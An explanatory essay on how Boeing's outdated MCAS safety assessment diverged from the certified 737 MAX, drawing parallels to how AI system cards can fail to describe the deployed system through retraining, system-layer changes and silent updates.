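# Gaps between safety documents and actual systems: the 737 MAX's MCAS and AI system cards

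## What safety assessments and system cards record

The flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner included MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could tilt a surface on the tail without a command from the pilots. Boeing's safety assessment for that surface gave a limit of 0.6 degrees per movement, but the limit was 2.5 degrees in the aircraft that airlines flew. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS pushed their noses down, and 346 people died.

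The outdated figure was one of many weaknesses. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the crashes to faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and grossly insufficient government oversight.

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers also publish safety documents. A system card reports an AI system's tests, risks and safeguards, and usually appears when the system is released. The developer can change the system both before and after release. Some laws now require documentation, but no authority certifies that the card matches the product. System cards and aircraft safety assessments differ greatly in form and legal weight, but either is useful only if it describes the aircraft or AI system that people actually use.

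### The stabilizer, the sensor and MCAS

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an airliner's tail. On the 737 MAX, an electric motor can pivot the whole surface through about 17 degrees. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabilizer's angle so that the aircraft holds its pitch without constant pressure on the control column. For quicker corrections, they push or pull the column to move the elevators, which are hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. If the stabilizer tilts far enough in the nose-down direction, pulling on the column may no longer hold the nose up.

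An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, using a vane on the side of the forward fuselage that turns to line up with the passing air. When that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash, traces MCAS to the MAX's engines, which were larger than the previous 737's and sat in redesigned housings. Boeing's tests and analysis showed that these changes would probably worsen the feel of the controls at high angles of attack. Certification rules do not allow the column to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. MCAS corrected the feel by moving the stabilizer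 to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

MCAS took its reading from only one of the two sensors. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the false reading lasted. On the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

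An automatic system's authority is how far it may move a control surface in one activation. The stabilizer could move at most 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. MCAS would have needed seven uncorrected activations to move it that far with an authority of 0.6 degrees, but only two with 2.5 degrees, as KNKT pointed out.

### How an aircraft safety argument is built

Aircraft certification assumes that parts will fail. The manufacturer must show that the worse a failure would be, the less often it will happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out this rule in the 1988 guidance that applied to the MAX. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines the current grades of failure.

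A safety assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA). Engineers list each system's functions, consider what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and grade each failure by the severity of its effect. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly the manufacturer must analyse it.

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour | Analysis |
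|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | No calculation required |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 | Fault tree and failure modes analysis not generally required |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | Both analyses |
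| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Both analyses, and no single failure may be the cause |

The 1988 guidance had only three grades. The hazardous grade came from an industry standard, SAE ARP4761, that manufacturers used alongside it.

In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers go through the components one at a time and work out what each failure would do, which tends to expose any single part on which too much depends. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a bad outcome, work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and combine the probabilities of those failures. If an accident requires two independent sensors to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the calculated probability is about 1 in 10 billion. The results go into the system safety assessment (SSA), in which the maker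 shows that the finished system's failures are acceptably rare for the harm they could do.

Because Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, it did not have to carry out either analysis, and a single sensor was acceptable. KNKT checked this against the MAX's short service history. About 250 aircraft had flown some 500,000 hours, which amounts to a million sensor-hours, with one sensor failure. That rate of 1 in a million is within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

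A rate calculated from one event is uncertain, however. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the wider 737 fleet had 25 activations of the stick shaker (a device that rattles the column to warn of a stall), mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about 1 per 10 million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure. At either rate, a single sensor would not have been reliable enough if the failure had been graded catastrophic.

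Boeing used a more severe grade, hazardous, for unwanted activation outside normal flight, in the range of speeds and manoeuvres that engineers call the operational envelope. This grade carried a limit of 1 in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes how the SSA met that limit. The calculation multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that region. The failure itself could therefore be as likely as 1 in 10,000, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. In the panel's view, the 1 in 1,000 figure is meant for choosing flight tests, and using it in this calculation was not standard practice.

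A wrong design figure can distort every later step in this chain, even if engineers carry out those steps correctly. Suppose engineers wrongly enter a movement of 0.6 degrees. In the simulator, pilots face a small disturbance and correct it easily. The failure gets a mild grade, so no fault tree is required and nobody has to justify the single sensor.

The figure also affects how much the argument depends on the pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a limit of 0.6 degrees would stop it after little more than two seconds, probably before the crew had responded. A limit of 2.5 degrees lets it run for about nine seconds, so the outcome depends on how quickly the crew responds.

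After raising the limit on MCAS in the 737 MAX, Boeing reviewed the functional hazard assessment and kept the hazard rating at "major". It gave the FAA an updated system description but did not update the stabilizer system safety assessment. KNKT, Indonesia's transportation safety committee, concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known of the change as a result.

### Certification and delegation

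A type certificate records the FAA's finding that an aircraft design meets the applicable safety rules. On 8 March 2017, the MAX received an amended version of a certificate that dates from 1967. The maker of a derivative aircraft like the MAX has to reassess only the parts it changed and the areas those changes affect. The FAA also delegates some certification work to authorised employees of the manufacturer, who approve it on the agency's behalf. Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. It also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. The Department of Transportation OIG, the office that audits the FAA's parent department, likewise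 found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS safety assessments until after the first crash. A regulator with such limited knowledge depends heavily on the manufacturer's documents, which makes an outdated figure in the SSA hard to catch.

### What a system card contains

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts in training. A card about a model alone describes how the developer produced the weights, what they are for and how they perform on tests. Users, however, interact with a deployed system, which combines the weights with instructions, filters, tools and serving software. A system card should cover all of these. Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, and Google and xAI's model cards are much the same sort of report as OpenAI and Anthropic's system cards.

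*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine developers disclose. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six compare those results with those of earlier versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long and reports scores for several variants of the model on different categories of unsafe output. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred pages and includes comparisons with earlier Opus models. Meta's card for Llama 4 covers cyberattacks, child safety, and chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. These cards have no counterpart to the aviation table above, and no common rule sets how rare a given harm must be before a model is released.

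Abraham and Bucknall divide the changes that a developer can make into three layers:

- **Model layer.** The developer can train the weights further, distil them into another model, or quantize them, which means storing the numbers at lower precision to save computing cost.
- **System layer.** This holds what surrounds the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies to the model), classifiers that screen requests and answers, retrieval of outside documents, tools, the routing that picks a model for each request, and the amount of computation that an answer may use.
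- **Surface layer.** A model can behave differently in a chatbot and through an API, the interface by which other companies' software calls it. A provider can also swap one model for another in the middle of a session.

Developers can change the system layer without changing the model's weights, and these changes can matter as much to a user as a round of training. For example, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on each.

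This makes a model's name less informative than it looks. A snapshot is a fixed version with an identifier that always refers to it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. To apply a card's results to the system they are using, outsiders need evidence that links the published evaluation to the exact system the provider now serves, which Abraham and Bucknall call a chain of custody. A snapshot identifier helps, but it does not show which system prompt or filters are running.

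### Three kinds of gap

A safety document can describe an earlier version of the system, as the stabilizer SSA did. Boeing decided on the higher limit in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, so the assessment was out of date by then. A system card would also be out of date if its scores came from a test version that the developer retrained before release.

A document can also describe a feature or safeguard that is absent or does not work. The MAX had such a gap apart from MCAS. Boeing's requirements said every aircraft should show an AOA DISAGREE alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, as about 20 per cent had. Boeing discovered this in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, judged that it did not affect safety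 and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator, so its pilots got no alert. Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary information, but KNKT thought its absence deprived crews of valid information about their situation. KNKT also noted that the aircraft did not match the system description on which its certification was based.

Finally, a document that was accurate when issued can become inaccurate if the developer later changes the system. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek announced those releases, whereas a silent update is a change to a system's behaviour that the developer does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

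Checking the document against the product on the day of issue would expose an outdated figure or a missing alert, but it would not catch changes made afterward. Later changes require a rule on when the developer must test again or revise the document.

A test can also cover the right version of a system and still predict its behaviour badly. Under FAA guidance, test pilots allow about one second to notice a malfunction and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat those four seconds as a design assumption. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer a little over 1 degree, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. The panel found no studies to support the guidance, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, the crew needed about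 3 minutes 40 seconds and went through 12 MCAS activations before they cut power to the stabilizer motor. The calculation used the right stabilizer speed but underestimated how long pilots would take to respond. An AI developer could likewise test exactly the snapshot it releases, with every filter in place, and still choose questions unlike those users ask.

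## 2012 to 2017: MCAS grows and its safety assessment does not

The 0.6-degree limit in Boeing's stabilizer assessment was correct when engineers wrote it for an early version of MCAS that operated only at high speed. Flight tests then revealed a second problem at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to address it without revising every document that described the system.

### The high-speed design

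Boeing originally developed MCAS to fix a handling problem in one manoeuvre, the wind-up turn, in which a test pilot banks the aircraft at high speed and pulls it into an ever tighter turn. On the MAX, pilots could feel the control column slacken as the turn tightened, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

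Boeing already had a function called MCAS on a military tanker version of its 767. Like the tanker's software, the first MAX version took its stabilizer commands from a table that held values only for high speed. Small stabilizer movements were enough at high speed because fast air pushes hard on the tail.

In late 2012, Boeing assessed the danger of this version activating when it should not. Test pilots flew a motion simulator while engineers moved the stabilizer as a faulty MCAS might, in one case up to the 0.6-degree limit and in another for three seconds. Boeing graded both failures as major. KNKT points out that the engineers did not simulate the fault that would cause the movement. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, along with warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The test pilots therefore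 had fewer warnings to deal with than an airline crew would.

In one simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the outcome catastrophic, because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. A Boeing engineer described the result in a November 2012 email, but the House Committee found that the company never shared it with the FAA. The result did not change the severity grade either. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that a crew would respond within three seconds, and it gave the same grade to a three-second runaway and to one that lasted until the pilot responded.

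### The plan to call MCAS an addition to speed trim

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS early but briefly. It showed 482 slides at a technical meeting in May 2012, and only two lines mentioned MCAS, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in Insurance Journal (2020). Boeing presented MCAS as a minor modification to speed trim, an existing system that automatically moved the stabilizer on older 737s as the aircraft's speed changed.

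A year later, Boeing employees discussed whether to use the name MCAS. In a company database entry of 21 May 2013, an employee complained that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since manuals and training would have to change, and suggested dropping the name and covering the function under "revised speed trim". According to the minutes of the meeting that followed, emphasising MCAS as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep the name inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee who was authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

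The concern about training was commercial. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with what the FAA calls Level B training, which can consist of lectures or computer lessons. On 4 May 2013, the programme's chief project engineer sent senior staff a list of open risks. One was that changes to the aircraft, including an autopilot change that MCAS required, might push Level B training beyond 16 hours.

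Boeing denies hiding anything. In a September 2020 letter to the House Committee, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had expressly called it new. Boeing also interpreted the 2013 records as a decision to keep the MCAS name. The committee accepted that MCAS was technically part of speed trim and that Boeing had given the FAA information about it. It objected to Boeing's purpose in describing MCAS that way, which is explicit in the minutes.

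The description also obscured two engineering differences between MCAS and speed trim. MCAS moved the stabilizer faster. It also required Boeing to disable a cutout while it was operating. Pulling back on a 737's column normally interrupts any electric nose-down movement of the stabilizer, so with the cutout disabled, a pilot's most natural reaction to a dropping nose would no longer stop the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review added that MCAS used the stabilizer to change the feel of the column, a purpose the regulations had never considered. Boeing's engineers did not see the function as novel, partly because the tanker already had it.

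In November 2012, Boeing had mocked up a cockpit light to warn pilots if MCAS failed to activate when needed. It dropped the light because MCAS was linked with speed trim, and the existing speed trim light would cover the same failure. A separate light would at least have made pilots aware that MCAS existed.

### The redesign of 30 March 2016

Flight tests then showed that the MAX behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, even with speed trim working. With the flaps up, the nose tended to rise as the aircraft approached the stall, when a pilot needs it to fall. KNKT notes that manufacturers often adjust control software during flight tests because stall behaviour is hard to predict by analysis, so a late change to MCAS was not unusual in itself.

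Boeing solved this by adding low-speed values to the MCAS table. At half the speed, air exerts about a quarter of the force on a surface held at the same angle, so the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. MCAS could now also act in straight flight, without the extra load of a tight turn.

The programme's senior leaders approved the redesign on 30 March 2016. According to the House Committee, the chief project engineer did not know at the time that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

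Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fit the 2012 version much better than the one Boeing's managers had just approved. The FAA made its decision based on a description that was already out of date, though the timing does not prove that whoever wrote to the agency knew about the new limit.

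Boeing also argued that the rules allowed it to leave MCAS out of the manuals, because they exclude information about things the crew does not control. MCAS worked automatically in the background, and Boeing did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation. KNKT found that the discussions had not considered what would happen if a sensor failed, and that nobody had formally recorded the reasoning in meeting minutes. In January 2017, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the table of differences between the MAX and its predecessor. The FAA left MCAS out of its final report on pilot training in July 2017.

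### How far the stabilizer could move before a pilot responded

The higher limit mattered most when a pilot was slow to respond. The table shows how far the stabilizer moves over time, assuming both versions of MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees per second.

| Time since MCAS began to move the stabilizer | Movement with a limit of 0.6 degrees | Movement with a limit of 2.5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54 degrees | 0.54 degrees |
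| 3 seconds | 0.60 degrees | 0.81 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.60 degrees | 1.08 degrees |
| 8 seconds | 0.60 degrees | 2.16 degrees |
| 9.3 seconds or more | 0.60 degrees | 2.50 degrees |

The stabilizer moves the same distance under both limits for the first two seconds. After four seconds, the time Boeing allowed for a pilot to notice and react, it has moved 80 per cent further under the higher limit than under the lower one. After a little over nine seconds, it has moved about four times as far, which is 60 per cent of the 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement available.

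The inquiries give the rate of 0.27 degrees per second for the certified aircraft but not separately for the 2012 version. KNKT's account suggests that the rate stayed the same. When Boeing reassessed the hazard in 2016, it relied on its earlier three-second trials, partly because MCAS still moved the stabilizer the same distance in three seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, that distance is 0.81 degrees, more than the original limit of 0.6 degrees. This fits Boeing's statement that it let MCAS run "to its authority and beyond" in the simulator. If the original version had instead needed ten seconds to move the stabilizer 0.6 degrees, it would have moved it only 0.24 degrees in four seconds, and the redesign would have increased the reliance on pilots even more.

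The same arithmetic applies to the catastrophic simulator result of 2012. In ten seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move 2.7 degrees. Under the original limit, a pilot would face that much movement only if the limit failed. After the redesign, MCAS could move the stabilizer nearly as far in a single activation while working as specified. The comparison is rough because the 2012 version worked at high speed, where each degree has more effect, and the 2.5-degree limit applied at low speed.

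Pilots took longer to undo the movement than MCAS took to make it. With the flaps up, their electric trim moved the stabilizer at 0.2 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Reversing a movement of 0.6 degrees meant holding the switch for three seconds, while reversing 2.5 degrees meant holding it for twelve and a half. If a pilot trimmed back only 1.5 degrees after each 2.5-degree activation, the stabilizer would be 1 degree too far nose-down after the first and 2 degrees after the second. A third activation would command another 2.5 degrees, and the stabilizer would reach the end of its travel.

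The Lion Air captain's responses in October 2018 show that the assumed reaction time was unreliable. He pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, as Boeing had expected. But he did not use the trim switch until MCAS had run for about ten seconds, long enough to reach its limit. At the second activation, he used the switch after eight seconds.

FAA rules require an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim has run for three seconds at the normal rate. For this certification test, Boeing used the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees, a figure unrelated to the limit on MCAS. At the MCAS rate, the test would have started from 0.81 degrees. The panel noted that Boeing had not chosen the higher rate, although a failure could move the stabilizer that fast.

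### Why the hazard stayed "major"

Boeing reconsidered the functional hazard assessment after the redesign, which had increased the low-speed limit fourfold. It reasoned that an unwanted activation was most dangerous at high speed, where the limit had barely changed, so that failure kept its 2012 grade of major. Boeing rated the low-speed failure as only minor. Because the overall grade follows the worst case, it stayed major.

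KNKT's report contradicts itself on whether a pilot ever tested the low-speed failure. According to one passage, Boeing evaluated the new maximum movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it minor. According to another, simulator pilots faced unwanted movements only up to the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees, never the full 2.5. The first passage draws on Boeing's requirements document and explanations, while the second is part of the investigators' analysis. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after the version that had only high-speed values, so if Boeing did run the low-speed test, it did not include the results in the safety assessment.

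Boeing also decided from engineering analysis that it did not need a three-second trial at low speed. Three seconds of movement would not reach the new limit, so Boeing treated this case as less serious than a full activation. The full activation was therefore the case to examine, and the accounts of the simulator work conflict about it.

All of this rested on four assumptions about pilots, which Boeing used for the flight controls of all its models:

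- Pilots would readily notice an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would promptly trim away any heavy force on the column.
- They would follow emergency procedures that they had learned by heart.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots also relied on the third assumption when they discussed repeated activations. They concluded that several would be no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to normal trim each time. But if the crew doesn't completely reverse each movement, the errors add up. On the accident flight, the force on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the 75-pound certification limit for a brief pull with both hands.

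These assumptions were standard in the industry, and FAA guidance supported them, so Boeing could reach the "major" grade without breaking an obvious rule. Because of that grade, Boeing was not required to do the analyses that might have challenged it. KNKT thought a failure modes and effects analysis would have exposed the dependence on one sensor and shown how the failure would look to a crew.

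Boeing did carry out one analysis that covered failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it examined only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already considered this case potentially catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed that the milder case, in which only one sensor failed and gave false readings, had changed. This failure could already cause misleading instrument readings and warnings on earlier 737s, and on the MAX it could also cause MCAS to move the tail.

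The limited review of derivative aircraft made this easy to overlook, because the sensor was unchanged from the previous 737, even though MCAS had changed the consequences of a false reading.

The safety assessment graded the same failure as hazardous if it occurred outside the normal flight range. But Boeing factored in the 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying there, so the more severe grade allowed a failure rate ten times higher than the milder one did.

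### The decision to use one sensor

The MAX had the hardware to compare its two angle-of-attack sensors. Each of its two flight control computers received readings from the sensor on its own side, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight and not affect it on the next.

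MCAS did not compare the two readings, and the "major" grade did not require it to. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), the inspector general also attributed this choice to the hazard grade, because Boeing's analysis had not found the risk to be catastrophic.

The House Committee found that Boeing engineers and a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015. In June 2016, less than three months after the redesign, people at Boeing asked in emails how false sensor data would affect MCAS and whether pilots could counter repeated activations. Colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and dismissed some of them. Neither Boeing nor its authorised employee told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. If Boeing had prepared a fault tree, it would have had to address the same questions in a written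 calculation.

### Which documents Boeing updated

Boeing described the redesigned MCAS in some documents and briefings, including some that reached the FAA.

| Document or briefing | What happened after the redesign | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS requirements | Revision D added the low-speed values; the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Functional hazard assessment | Boeing reviewed it and kept the "major" grade | KNKT |
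| Flight-control System Description | Boeing updated it and gave it to the FAA | KNKT |
| Briefing for FAA flight-test staff | Boeing explained the wider speed range and the higher limit before the certification flights | KNKT |
| Stabilizer system safety assessment | Boeing did not update it; the analysis stopped at Revision C of the requirements | KNKT; Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Boeing did not add the low-speed function | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
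| Certification plans | Boeing did not add the low-speed function or its role in meeting the stall rules | Joint Authorities Technical Review |
| Flight crew operations manual | Boeing removed MCAS with the FAA's agreement | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |

The safety assessment covered Revision C, which had only high-speed values, but the aircraft flew with Revision E. When KNKT's investigators read the assessment after the crash, it still listed an unwanted activation up to the original limit of 0.6 degrees.

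Boeing said the assessment needed no revision because high speed remained the critical case. This explains the unchanged grade but does not justify leaving the outdated figure in place. Readers could not question Boeing's reasoning about the 2.5-degree limit if they did not know the limit existed.

The hazard assessment is harder to classify because KNKT found that Boeing had reviewed it, while the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its hazard and safety assessments consistently. Both findings can be true, since Boeing kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal coordination sheets and sent the FAA only a summary. The sheet that set out the redesign, dated 30 March 2016, also contained the ten-second simulator result from 2012. An FAA engineer who had received it could have considered the higher limit alongside the evidence that a slow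 response might be catastrophic.

### What reached the FAA before certification

FAA pilots who flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. But AIN reported that key certification engineers, and the staff who approved the level of pilot training, told the inspector general they had not known. These were the people best placed to question the hazard grade and the removal of MCAS from the manual.

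The updated System Description did not close this gap. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents submitted for certification would not have made FAA technical staff aware of MCAS's structure, inputs or the limits of its authority. The panel had not seen the contents of Boeing's briefings, so its conclusion applies only to the documents.

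The assessments also came late. The panel found that the FAA received the hazard summary and preliminary safety assessment only when it authorised certification flight tests, which KNKT dates to August 2016. According to the inspector general, Boeing did not provide its formal risk assessments for MCAS until November 2016 and January 2017, more than four years into a roughly five-year process. FAA managers told the inspector general that this timing was not unusual. By then the aircraft was already flying, and adding a second sensor input would have meant changing and retesting a nearly finished design. The Columbian reported that the assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

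The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing. Staffing helps to explain such decisions. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that acted for the FAA, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers, and was also responsible for Boeing's other airliners. The agency also relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and Boeing had not identified MCAS as one of them.

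The FAA finished its certification flights in February 2017 and approved the aircraft on 8 March. In April, Indonesian officials visited Boeing to validate the certificate for their country, and the presentation of the aircraft's systems mentioned MCAS. No rule required anyone to compare the limit in the software with the limit in the safety assessment at any point in this process.

### The missing AOA DISAGREE alert

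For the AOA DISAGREE alert, by contrast, the certified description matched what Boeing intended, but most delivered MAX aircraft did not. The alert had worked on the previous 737, but the MAX software made it work only on aircraft with an optional indicator.

The alert would not have stopped MCAS, which did not respond to it, but would have pointed to the source of the problem. On the Lion Air aircraft, the two sensors differed by more than twice the alert's threshold from shortly after the take-off roll began. The crew instead saw airspeed and altitude warnings caused by the false angle-of-attack reading. KNKT found that the missing alert made the fault harder to diagnose for the pilots and for maintenance staff, who had a separate procedure for tracing an angle-of-attack disagreement.

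The alert also shows that the aircraft could compare the two sensors. Boeing had specified such a comparison to inform the crew but did not use one to decide whether MCAS should move the stabilizer.

Optional equipment made the cockpit even less consistent. Some aircraft had a head-up display, which projects flight information in the pilot's line of sight. It included an angle-of-attack (AOA) gauge even if the airline had not ordered one for the main display. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether the head-up display also showed the AOA DISAGREE alert, so the two pilots might have had different information about the same fault.

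When the FAA (2021) reviewed the MAX for its return to service, it treated the missing alert as a safety issue separate from MCAS's authority and its reliance on a single sensor.

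## 2018 to 2026: how the MCAS gap was found and what aviation changed

The outdated limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer survived certification partly because few people knew both the old and new figures. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees, but FAA specialists who relied on the stabilizer safety assessment had only the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Airlines and pilots had neither figure, because Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals and did not publish its safety assessments. Both figures became public as a result of a crash, a message to airlines and a newspaper investigation, and official investigators then worked out how they had come to differ.

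### The flight recorder, the airline message and the newspaper

Divers recovered the Lion Air aircraft's flight data recorder from the Java Sea on 1 November 2018, three days after the crash. It had stored the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors, the stabilizer's position, and separate traces for the pilots' trim commands and the automatic ones. Investigators could see from this data that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down and how far the stabilizer had moved each time, but not what limit on that movement Boeing had given the FAA.

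The first instructions to pilots did not name MCAS. On 7 November, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for runaway stabilizer trim to the MAX's flight manual. Three days later, Boeing sent airlines a message that named MCAS and gave its limit as 2.5 degrees. Anyone who also had the safety assessment could now see that the two limits did not match, but hardly anyone outside Boeing and the FAA had it.

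The Seattle Times published a comparison of MCAS with its safety assessment on 17 March 2019, a week after the second crash. Engineers who knew the assessment had described it to the newspaper on condition of anonymity. The newspaper reported that MCAS could move the tail more than four times as far as the assessment stated, and that the assessment had overlooked that MCAS could reset and act again. An FAA engineer told the newspaper that the agency had believed the limit was 0.6 degrees. The newspaper had asked Boeing and the FAA to respond to its findings before the second crash. It needed insiders to learn the assessment's figure, because the flight recorder and the airline message could supply only the actual one.

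### What the official inquiries could see

The FAA had begun its own review by then. In early January 2019, nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service, its engineers met with Boeing several times and analysed MCAS in detail for the first time. Several certification engineers told the inspector general that nobody had given them a full picture of MCAS before, The Columbian reported. The FAA could have demanded the same explanation during certification, but after the crash it knew which function to ask about.

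*Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA's draft report on the review concluded that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed on 10 March, and they never completed it because they considered that events had made it outdated.

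The Joint Authorities Technical Review had much wider access to documents. Its 28 members and their chair worked from May to September 2019 and spent two weeks examining certification documents and related data that Boeing held. There they found that the safety assessment was two revisions behind the MCAS requirements. Anyone with both documents could have found this at any time before certification by comparing the revision letters, without flight data or new calculations.

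Panel members also tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that its manual trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel in the aircraft. The difference mattered because pilots need that wheel after they cut power to the stabilizer motor. The panel also learned that Boeing had kept its aircraft-wide failure analysis as an internal document, although the European regulator had already recommended including it among the certification documents.

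Even this panel could not see everything. US export controls and the confidentiality rules for accident investigations kept some information from its members.

The inspector general could question FAA staff about what they had known. Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao requested a factual history of the certification on 19 March 2019, and several members of Congress made similar requests. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) responded with a timeline from Boeing's application in January 2012 to the second crash, but made no recommendations at that stage. Its interviews are the best evidence of how knowledge of the redesign spread through the agency, though they rely on people describing, after two fatal crashes, what they themselves had not known.

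Congress had access to Boeing's internal correspondence. Over 18 months, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure sent 12 letters requesting records and received about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Its staff conducted two dozen official interviews, and whistleblowers gave it more records. The committee could therefore report facts that no certification document contained, such as the 2012 simulator test in which a slow response proved catastrophic.

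The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report thought that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules showed that the regulatory system itself was flawed. The senior Republicans on the committee and its aviation subcommittee responded to the inspector general's timeline in a statement carried by the trade publication AJOT. They concluded that the FAA had followed its process and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. The Department of Transportation OIG later agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the Democratic staff did not regard this as a defence.

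### How much of the review the FAA delegated

A certification plan sets out how the manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. By late 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 plans to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to the inspector general's figures in The Columbian. The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share at about 40 per cent. It also noted that the FAA did not seem to delegate the acceptance of such plans widely.

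The FAA also delegated the review of MCAS's safety documents to Boeing. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment had recommended this, and he told the inspector general that he had not known at the time that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. The outdated description therefore affected both the technical review and the decision about who would do it.

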